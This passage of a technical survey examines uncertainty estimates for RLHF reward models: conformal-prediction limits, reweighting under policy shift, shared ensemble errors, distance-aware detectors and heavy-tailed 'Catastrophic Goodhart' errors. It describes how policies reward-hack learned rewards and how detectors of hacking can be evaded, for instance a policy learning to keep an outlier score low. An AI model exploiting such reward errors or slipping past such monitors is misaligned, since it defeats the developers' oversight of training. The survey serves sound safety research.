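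A gold reward model avoids the problem because it gives the actual error directly, so Zhang and colleagues could compare their uncertainty estimate with it. Such a test measures uncertainty about the gold model's scores, not about human judgements.

### What pooling hides

With human votes, the usual solution is to pool cases. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the standard way to measure it is to sort predictions into bins by their stated probability. The expected calibration error is the average difference between prediction and outcome across the bins:

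$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed share}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $m$. If 600 predictions average 60% and come true 57% of the time, and another 400 average 90% and come true 80% of the time, the error is $0.6 \times 0.03 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.058$.

A low calibration error doesn't mean individual predictions are right. Researchers normally count each preference pair in both orders, so a reward model that predicts 50% for every pair has a calibration error of exactly zero.

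Intervals have the same problem. Suppose a reward model's 90% intervals contain the true value in 95% of familiar cases, which make up 94% of the test set, and in only 10% of the remaining, unfamiliar ones. The overall coverage is

$$0.94 \times 0.95 + 0.06 \times 0.10 = 0.899$$

The intervals look almost perfect overall, but they nearly always fail on the 6% of replies that are unfamiliar. If training then shifts the policy until 60% of its replies are unfamiliar, coverage falls to 44%, even though the reward model has not changed.

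### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives intervals a guaranteed coverage rate even if the model behind them is bad. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, a developer sets aside cases not used in training, say 99 pairs with a measured reward gap. The developer computes the reward model's absolute error on each pair and takes the 90th smallest. The interval for a new pair is the predicted gap plus or minus that error.

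If the new pair comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument does not depend on the shape of the reward or on how the errors are distributed, so statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free.

In this form, every interval has the same width. The developer can first divide each error by the model's uncertainty estimate, which makes the intervals wider where that estimate is larger. This corrects the estimate's overall scale, but an estimate that is too small for forged court summonses and too large for poems will stay that way.

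The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals are never right for patients under 25 but are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%. A young patient would want conditional coverage, meaning a 95% chance of a correct interval for patients with exactly the same characteristics.

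### What no method can guarantee

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can guarantee useful conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution of the data. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every point that has zero probability of recurring exactly. This is because a finite sample can never rule out a sudden jump at such a point, and any finite interval would be wrong for some distribution with that kind of jump.

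Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, one that requires coverage of $1-\alpha$ within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population, rather than at every point. An easy way to get this is to use intervals that miss at most $\alpha\delta$ of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in one group of size $\delta$, the miss rate in that group is then at most $\alpha$. With this method, 90% coverage in every group as large as the unfamiliar 6% requires overall coverage of 99.4%. If errors are normally distributed, the intervals are then about two-thirds wider than ordinary 90% intervals.

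Their main theorem shows that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this crude solution if no exact case has a positive probability of recurring. The solution may be practical for a moderate $\delta$, since split conformal prediction at 99.4% needs at least 166 calibration cases to give a finite interval, but it is not practical for small groups. Optimisation can easily lead a policy into a group that makes up only one case in 10,000, and protecting every group of that size would take 99,999 calibration cases, or about 9 million votes at 91 votes each.

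More useful guarantees are possible if the developer restricts the groups in advance. With a fixed list, such as code, poems and medical advice, the developer can calibrate separately within each group, and nine cases per group are enough for a finite 90% interval. The groups can also be neighbourhoods, each containing all the cases within some distance of a given one, as long as each holds a share of at least $\delta$. For a new case, Barber and colleagues compute the required width in every allowed group that contains it and use the largest.

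Whether this gives usefully narrow intervals depends on how flexible the family of groups is. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the family can split in every possible way. For balls in $d$ dimensions it is $d+1$, so for the 2,048 features in Liu and colleagues' reward model it is 2,049. A theorem for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee implies that 1,023 or fewer cases are too few to improve on the crude solution. Another theorem shows that intervals of this form can have nearly the best possible widths, but it requires many more cases, around 9 million for $\delta = 0.06$ if its unspecified constant is 1. Because conditional coverage is impossible, *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) also aims for a weaker target.

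### The limit for votes

All of this assumes the developer can measure the gap for each calibration pair. With only one vote per pair, conformal prediction can predict only the next vote. If 65% of people prefer A, the only prediction that is right at least 90% of the time is "A or B".

An interval for the share itself would be more informative, but Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that it can't be both distribution-free and narrow. The proof relies on the same fact as the argument about single votes. If no pair comes up twice, the votes look identical whether 65% of people prefer the first reply in every pair, or everyone prefers the first reply in 65% of pairs and the second in the rest. A method that has to work in both cases must therefore produce intervals that often reach 0% or 100%.

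For a constant share $t$ of at most one half and a miss rate $\alpha$ below $t$, the average length of the intervals is at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2t}$$

For a share above one half, $t$ is the share that prefers the other reply. With a share of 65% and 90% coverage, $t$ is 0.35 and the average interval must have a width of at least 0.857, or about 86 percentage points. The bound doesn't depend on the number of votes, so collecting more votes doesn't lower it.

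There are two ways around this limit. One is to collect repeated votes on the same pair. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives intervals that shrink to zero as data accumulate if the number of possible cases is finite. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, prove more precisely that the intervals can shrink only if the effective number of distinct cases is smaller than the square of the sample size. Counting repeats helps explain the square. 100,000 votes form about five billion pairs of votes, so if the votes are distributed evenly over a billion possible comparisons, about five pairs of votes fall on the same comparison. Only those repeats show how much votes on the same comparison vary. Long replies sampled from a language model almost never repeat by chance, so a developer who wants repeated votes has to ask for them.

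The other way is to assume something about the reward. Liu and colleagues assume it is linear in known features, and their confidence intervals narrow as votes accumulate. Assuming only that the share changes gradually is safer but requires many more votes. Barber notes that the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate then shrinks as $n^{-1/(2+d)}$ with $n$ votes and $d$ features. Halving the error takes 16 times as many votes with two features and 4,096 times as many with ten. With 2,048 features, no dataset would be large enough unless the replies vary in only a few directions.

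The theorems therefore imply that whether a narrow local interval is correct depends on an assumption, such as linearity or smoothness, that we cannot fully check using single votes. They don't imply that every such interval is wrong.

### Reweighting for a new policy

Even marginal coverage requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases, and training a policy changes the source. If people's verdict on any given pair stays the same and only the mix of pairs changes, statisticians speak of covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapt conformal prediction to this situation by giving each calibration case a weight

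$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of } x \text{ under the new distribution}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ under the old one}}$$

The developer then takes the weighted 90th percentile of the errors instead of the ordinary one. The developer also gives the new case a weight and treats its unknown error as infinite.

In a test on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of cases when the distribution stayed the same and 82.2% after an artificial shift. Intervals computed with the true weights covered 90.8% under the shift.

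For a language model, the weights are unusually easy to obtain, because one can compute a reply's probability under both the old and the new policy. The trouble is their size. The KL divergence is the average of $\log w$ over the new policy's replies, so a policy that has moved 10 nats has typical weights of around $e^{10}$, or 22,000. A few calibration cases then carry nearly all the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues describe this loss with the effective sample size,

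$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

When $n$ cases from an old policy are reweighted to represent a new one, the effective sample size is at most about $n\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ for large $n$, where KL is the divergence of the new policy from the old in nats. If each case compares one reply from the old policy with a fixed reference reply, a shift of 10 nats reduces 100,000 cases to an effective sample of fewer than five. Best-of-1,000 selection, a shift of 5.9 nats, leaves about 200.

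Reweighting can't help where there are no data. The theorem assumes that the old distribution gives some probability to everything the new one can produce. A language model technically meets this condition, since it gives every string a tiny probability, but the weights then become so large that the intervals are infinite. An interval becomes infinite when the new case has more than 10% of the total weight. With 1,000 calibration cases whose weights add up to about 1,000, this happens to any reply that has become more than 111 times as probable. An infinite interval is valid, but it doesn't help the developer decide whether to trust the reward.

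Some methods avoid infinite intervals by leaving out the difficult cases. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) limits the size of the weights and drops new cases that have too little calibration data nearby. In tests on predicting molecular properties, this reduced the gap between target and actual coverage by over 50% compared with existing methods. But the guarantee applies only to the cases that remain. For a policy trained on a learned reward, the dropped cases would probably include the unfamiliar, high-scoring replies that the developer was worried about.

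Reweighting also doesn't fix the pooling problem. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) has an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Because the weights average 1, the region must contain roughly one in 2,000 calibration cases and about 1% of the new cases. A developer with 1,000 calibration cases may well have none from the region, and overall coverage could stay close to 90% even if every interval in the region were wrong.

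### A comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, uses pooled measures of this kind to compare four methods: an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks in a policy trained by direct preference optimisation, and a Laplace approximation for a linear head. The researchers trained each method on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and tested it on RewardBench. The underlying language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the researchers used the LoRA and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion because of the compute those methods need.

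Each method gives every reply a reward interval, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two replies don't overlap. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 pairs as follows:

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked correctly | 400 | 400 |
| Ranked wrongly | 40 | 160 |

The confident-true rate is 40% and the confident-false rate is 4%. With $W$ for the share of correct rankings, here 80%, the researchers combine the two rates into a ranking score:

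$$\frac{\text{confident-true rate}}{W + 0.2(1-W)} - \frac{\text{confident-false rate}}{(1-W) + 0.2W}$$

which is $0.476 - 0.111 = 0.365$ in this example.

This score can favour overconfidence. If the same reward model had intervals of zero width, all its predictions would count as confident and its score would rise to 0.397, even though it would no longer express any uncertainty. The researchers also limited calibration error when choosing settings, but this doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. Their bound error measures how far the observed share in a bin lies outside the average predicted bound. Intervals of zero width have a bound error of zero if the predicted probabilities are well calibrated on average, as do intervals that always run from 0% to 100%.

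The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the starting model mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model frozen depended most on the starting model, and they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods when it was a general-purpose one. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As size increased, the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident in their other predictions.

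For the two models that the researchers examined most closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and trained on UltraFeedback, the calibration error was below 0.1 and the bound error below 0.01 for all four methods. Across all settings, the bound error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model. These are good results for average calibration, but the intervals have no stated coverage rate, such as 90%. They extend two standard deviations on either side for the ensemble of small heads and for dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Laplace approximation. A low bound error therefore doesn't show that any of the standard deviations is the right size.

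The researchers left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates without its complications. RewardBench's pairs are fixed, so none of the replies came from a policy trained against the reward models in the comparison. Training pushes such a policy toward replies whose reward is too high, and a method with a bound error below 0.01 on RewardBench could have a much larger error on those replies. A developer could test this by stopping a training run partway, sampling 100 pairs of the policy's current replies and collecting 91 votes on each pair. These 9,100 votes would be fewer than a sixth of the comparisons in UltraFeedback, but they would check the estimates only for the policy at that stage of training.

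## Uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar regions

Human comparisons limit what the reward can be near the replies that people compared. Far from those replies, the network still outputs a reward and an uncertainty estimate, but both depend on the prior, the network's architecture and the features it has learned. The uncertainty estimate can then be much too small if the network's confidence grows with distance from the data, if the network represents a new kind of reply with the same features as a familiar one, or if every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake.

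### Confidence that grows with distance

The output of a network of rectified linear units eventually becomes linear along any straight path away from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this to prove that such classifiers become arbitrarily confident. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, the class scores eventually equal $\alpha Vx + a$, with $V$ and $a$ fixed. The gaps between the scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, provided no two classes have the same slopes.

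The same arithmetic applies to a reward model that compares replies. In the length example, the fitted line $0.9x$ predicts that 86% of people prefer an answer at $x = 2$ to one at $x = 0$, and that 99.99% prefer one at $x = 10$ to one at $x = 0$. The true reward is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, so people would split evenly on the first pair. It is −40 at $x = 10$, so almost everyone would reject the longer answer in the second. Dividing every score by ten doesn't help, because the model then reaches 99.99% at $x = 100$.

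Hein and colleagues also consider a network that behaves differently because it adds up bell-shaped functions $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the input to a training example. Far from all the examples, every term approaches zero and the classes become almost equally likely. If the weights of two classes differ by 10 in total and $\gamma = 1$, every input more than 2.5 units from the data gets a probability between 49% and 51%.

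The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded, or to most language models, which rescale their internal features to a limited size before the last layer. A linear head on such features gives bounded scores, but it can still be wrong with high confidence.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that a Gaussian over the weights, even only those of the last layer, keeps the confidence below 1. For a reward gap with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, they use the approximation

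$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

Far from the data, $m$ and $s$ both grow in proportion to the distance, so the fraction approaches a constant. This limits the model's confidence usefully only if the constant is small. In the length example with 10,000 votes, $m$ is $0.9x$ and $s$ is about $0.1x$, so the fraction approaches 14.4. The model would then predict that all but one person in 1.7 million prefer an extremely long answer. If $s$ were equal to $x$, the predicted share would approach 81%. Collecting a hundred times as many votes between 0 and 0.2 would reduce $s$ to $0.01x$ and push the prediction even closer to certainty, although none of those votes would concern long answers.

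A wider prior lowers the confidence far away, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that it also makes the model underconfident on familiar inputs. Their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), attributes the overconfidence far away to the variance, which grows only with the square of the distance when the network has finitely many features. They add a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many features, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, and the prediction returns to 50%.

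This would also help a pessimistic reward, which remained a straight line when the standard deviation was proportional to $x$. If the standard deviation is proportional to $x^{1.5}$ instead, the penalised reward is $0.9x - cx^{1.5}$, which peaks at $x = 0.36/c^2$ for any positive $c$, so a policy would stop there. But the peak is at 1 if $c = 0.6$ and at 36 if $c = 0.1$, and votes on short answers provide little evidence about which value of $c$ is right.

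*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) achieves something similar without a Gaussian, by adding an extra class whose probability dominates far from the data. In a reward model, this class would mean "cannot tell".

A more recent method for language models is still insensitive to distance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) asks how much a reward model's last-layer weights $w$ would have to change before a reply's advantage changed sign. The advantage is the reply's reward minus the average for a group of replies to the same prompt, and its sign determines whether training makes the reply more or less likely. With $h$ for the reply's features and $\bar h$ for their average over the group, the smallest such change is

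$$\frac{|w^\top(h - \bar h)|}{\|h - \bar h\|}$$

If a reply moves ten times further from the others in the same direction, the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold, so the ratio stays the same and the reply looks as trustworthy as before. The paper's Laplace version gives the probability that the advantage has the wrong sign, which doesn't change either because the advantage and its standard deviation grow by the same factor. In a third version, which allows errors in the features instead of the weights, the distant reply looks ten times safer.

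### New replies with old features

Distance in feature space helps identify unfamiliar replies only if their features are unfamiliar too. The forged court summons got a small standard deviation because the network represented it as an ordinary formal reply. When a network gives two different replies the same features, which is called feature collapse, everything computed from those features is the same for both, including the reward, the Laplace uncertainty and the disagreement between any number of heads.

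Training on comparisons does little to preserve distinctions that did not affect the votes. If no vote depended on whether a document was forged, the ability to tell forged documents from genuine ones does not reduce the preference-fitting loss. The network may keep that ability from pretraining, but it may also lose it when developers train the whole network on the votes. After such training, a reward model can be better at ranking familiar replies but less able to recognise unfamiliar ones.

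Ensembles of whole networks offer some protection, since one member may keep a distinction that another loses. But all the members learn from the same votes and usually start from the same pretrained network, so they may well lose the same distinctions.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) ran the main early test of whether more varied ensembles avoid shared errors. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task at each size.

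The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that agree with the article. The reward models for the first two were trained on human comparisons, while the third task's reward model judged the factual consistency of each summary on its own. In the first two tasks, a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair was meant to limit the arbitrary offsets.

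The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when selecting replies. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 points above the average summary. Scores from models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed showed 89% of that gain, and scores from models with different pretraining showed 76%. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining. Reward models from the same pretraining run therefore share errors, and comparing them with models from a different run reveals some of those errors.

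Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models, varying either the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed. They used each ensemble's mean score to choose among 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies. A larger T5 reward model compared the chosen response with an ordinary one from the starting policy, and the table gives the share of prompts on which the chosen response won.

| Task and reward model size | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
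|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Using different pretraining seeds helped most in every row. The rule for combining the scores mattered less, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

Reinforcement learning moved the policies further from their starting point and made the differences larger. The next table shows the larger model's average score for the trained policies, again using the ensemble mean. A smaller KL weight lets the policy move further.

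| Task, reward model size and KL weight | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770M, 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Summaries, 770M, 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Dialogue, 220M, 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Dialogue, 220M, 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

On summaries, weakening the penalty lowered the score for the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble but raised it for the pretraining ensemble. On dialogue with the smallest reward models, overoptimisation occurred even with the pretraining ensemble, though far less than with the others.

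The judge had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, so it might share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also asked PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, to choose between replies. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' results to those of single models, but its judgments showed more overoptimisation than the first judge's, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point. On dialogue, the difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-32 selection was not statistically significant.

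For factual consistency, ensembles brought only small gains and the pretraining seed hardly mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models had learned the same simple strategy of favouring short summaries that contain little information.

They found five such habits that pretraining ensembles did not prevent:

| Task | What changed during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
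| Dialogue | The share of replies in list format rose from about 8% in the comparisons to roughly 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | The longest overlap with the original post doubled |
| News summaries | Length fell rapidly |
| News summaries | The share containing numbers fell rapidly |

Policies trained on single members changed in the same ways, although lists surged with only three of the five members. The human comparisons gave little support for such large changes. People slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the summaries they had seen were much shorter than those the policies wrote. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies. These figures measure how much the policies changed, not how much worse people would find each change, and some of the added lists may have been useful.

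Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles are good at detecting close comparisons. If a small change in the weights would reverse which of two replies scores higher, the members will probably disagree. A policy trained on the ensemble moves away from such cases, towards replies that every member scores highly. If all the members have learned that longer replies are better, they all keep giving higher scores as replies get longer, and their disagreement stays small relative to the reward.

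These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, probably because human judgements contain shared biases that randomly flipped labels do not. A later theoretical paper, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), treats the learned reward and its error as changing with the policy.

Newer reward models that output a distribution may still have this problem. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) measures a reply's uncertainty by the overlap between reward distributions, and reports that penalising this uncertainty reduced reward hacking and improved the final policy. But overlap falls as the distributions' means move apart. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap measure is 0.61 when the means differ by 2 and 0.0003 when they differ by 8. If more overlap counts as more uncertainty, a reply with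 an implausibly high score can be rated as very certain unless its predicted variance also grows.

### Measuring distance from the data

An estimate can be uncertain because two replies are nearly tied or because they are unlike anything in the data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that both matter and that most methods mainly capture the first. Its method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), first appeared in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020).

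SNGP replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) writes its variance as

$$u^2 = \phi^\top(\Psi^\top\Psi + I)^{-1}\phi, \qquad \phi = \cos(Wf + b)$$

where $f$ holds the network's ordinary features, $W$ and $b$ are random numbers that training never changes, and each row of $\Psi$ is the $\phi$ of one training example. This resembles the Laplace formula, but the cosines always lie between −1 and 1, so the score can't keep rising as $f$ moves away from the data. With enough random features, the variance instead rises towards its prior value. That addresses confidence that grows with distance. It also avoids shared errors in one sense, because the variance doesn't depend on several networks disagreeing.

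To prevent feature collapse, SNGP tries to keep distances in $f$ roughly proportional to distances between inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \|f(x) - f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x')$$

The lower limit stops the network from merging different inputs, and the upper limit stops it from exaggerating trivial differences. SNGP enforces both by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. If a layer adds a correction to its input, and the correction can change by at most half as much as the input does, the layer multiplies distances by between 0.5 and 1.5. Ten such layers together multiply distances by between about 0.001 and 58, so two different inputs still can't get identical features, but their features may be very close.

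In tests on images and text, SNGP was competitive with deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs while using only one network. The tests used classifiers, not reward models under optimisation. For text, the method also requires a suitable distance $d$, which is difficult to choose. If $d$ puts "Take this with alcohol" close to "Never take this with alcohol", a network that preserves $d$ will give them similar features.

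A cheaper approach leaves the network alone and fits a Gaussian to the features of familiar replies. With mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new reply is

$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations a reply lies from the average, allowing for features that vary together. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance to detect reward hacking. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each reply into a small set of latent variables. Training rewards these variables for predicting human preferences and penalises them for carrying any other information about the reply. This information bottleneck is meant to remove irrelevant cues such as length.

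Unlike most tests of uncertainty, theirs uses replies from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They had GPT-4 identify the hacked replies and compared all the replies with those from the starting policy. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked replies consistently appeared as outliers in the latent space, while normal replies from the trained policies stayed close to the starting distribution. If the latent variables are normally distributed, the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each reply a p-value. The Mahalanobis outlier probability is the share of replies with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. A developer can track it during training to decide when to stop.

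By contrast, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) ranks the samples in a test set by their estimated uncertainty and measures the reward error on the more certain half. This shows whether the ranking is useful on the test set, but not on an optimised policy's replies.

Miao and colleagues also subtract a penalty for large Mahalanobis distances during training. Because $D^2$ grows with the square of the distance, the penalty eventually outgrows any reward that rises linearly across the latent space. The penalty doesn't rely on disagreement within an ensemble, so it could catch an error that all the members share, though how well it does so depends on the kind of error.

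Some of the changes that Eisenstein and colleagues found would be hard to detect from a single reply. About 8% of familiar replies contained lists, so a list alone doesn't put a reply among the most unusual 1%. The change is obvious only across many replies. In a set of 100 familiar replies, about 8 would contain lists, give or take 3, but about 50 of every 100 replies from the trained policy did. A developer therefore needs to compare distributions as well as score individual replies.

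High-dimensional features also make outliers harder to detect. Suppose a hack moves replies by three standard deviations in one direction. A test at the 1% level flags about 66% of these replies when there is one latent variable, but about 5% when there are 100, because ordinary variation in the other 99 hides the shift. Compressing the features reduces this problem, which may be one reason hacked replies stand out in InfoRM's latent space.

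But compression can also cause feature collapse. If no comparison depended on whether a document was forged, information about forgery doesn't help to predict preferences, and compression favours discarding it. The outlier probability is therefore more convincing as a detector of exaggerated familiar features than of new kinds of behaviour. GPT-4's labels can't settle whether it detects new kinds, because a hack that GPT-4 doesn't recognise is labelled as a normal reply. Once training penalises the distance, a low outlier probability is weaker evidence that a reply is normal, since the policy has learned to keep that probability low.

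### Conflict between the policy and the reward model

The starting policy can provide a second opinion. A language model that already writes good replies gives bad ones a low probability, so a reply that the reward model likes and the policy finds very unlikely deserves suspicion. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, measure this with a conflict score:

$$\text{PACS} = \left|\frac{r(y) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y) - \mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

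The means and standard deviations come from several replies to the same prompt. If a reply's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability under the policy is 1 below, the score is the difference, 2.5. Subtracting the prompt's average reward removes the reward's arbitrary offset. A second measure compares how the policy and the reward model rank all the replies. Eight replies form 28 pairs, and if the two rankings agree on 18 pairs and disagree on 10, the measure is (18 − 10)/28, or about 0.29.

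High conflict between the policy and the reward model can mean that the reward model is wrong or that it is correcting the policy. To study both cases, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model on mostly different categories of harm, which left some categories unfamiliar to both. In one of these, environmental damage, the reward model gave a high reward of 3.91 to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, while the policy gave that advice a low probability. In another, the reward model penalised a harmless reply that the policy gave a high probability.

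They then obtained new labels for the high-conflict replies from a stronger reward model and retrained the reward model and the policy. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen replies. The scores below come from the stronger reward model. Lower safety scores and higher helpfulness scores are better.

| Reward model | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
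| Original | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Retrained on random replies | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Retrained on high-conflict replies | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Results were similar when GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the advantage doesn't depend on using the same model as labeller and judge. However, the random group's results improved at stricter conflict thresholds, even though these select fewer replies and so shrink the random group too. On safety, where lower scores are better, its score fell from 2.27 at the lowest threshold to −0.64 at the highest. Conflict can't explain an improvement among randomly chosen replies, so some of the difference between runs must have another cause.

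The score uses the log-probability of the whole reply, which normally falls with every added word, so a reply can show conflict merely because it is long. More seriously, the score can't detect an error on which the policy and the reward model agree. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues consider agreement fairly safe because they assume a strong starting policy. That assumption is doubtful if the policy and the reward model come from the same pretrained model, or if the policy already has the tendency that the reward model exaggerates. But the policy is a different network from the reward model, so it may keep a distinction that the reward model has lost. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation also prevents the score from growing simply because the rewards are large.

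### How large the unseen errors can be

If a detector misses some errors, the damage depends on how large those errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study whether a KL penalty limits this damage. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, as with a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

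With heavy-tailed error, they prove that some policy earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time, but occasionally produces a reply with an enormous error. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and a policy raises the probability of such replies to $10/t$:

| | $t = 1{,}000$ | $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
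|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion billion |
| Probability under the new policy | 1% | 0.001% |
| Rise in average proxy reward | At least 10 | At least 10 |
| KL divergence | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve the same gain in average proxy reward with less KL divergence from the original policy by producing rarer replies with more extreme errors. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes under the new policy, because nearly all the replies are the same as before, so almost all of the gain in proxy reward is error. If the error were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising its average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

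Standard deviations are also a poor guide to errors of this kind. Under a normal distribution, an error of ten standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. Under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed example, the probability is about 1 in 4,800. Subtracting one or two standard deviations from the estimated reward would leave most of such an error in place.

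The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to make both the reward and the KL divergence grow large. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, where making rare hacks more extreme might raise the reward more than improving ordinary replies would.

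The proven result for light-tailed error is more hopeful. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true reward without limit. Selecting only replies whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold gives the same contrast between light and heavy tails, under slightly stronger conditions.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model, Starling's rewards looked roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards did too, while Starling's were ambiguous because of an outlier. Samples of this size provide little information about events rarer than one in tens of thousands, so they also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against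 an average of 0.33, but Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, about the same as choosing the best of 1.7 million replies.

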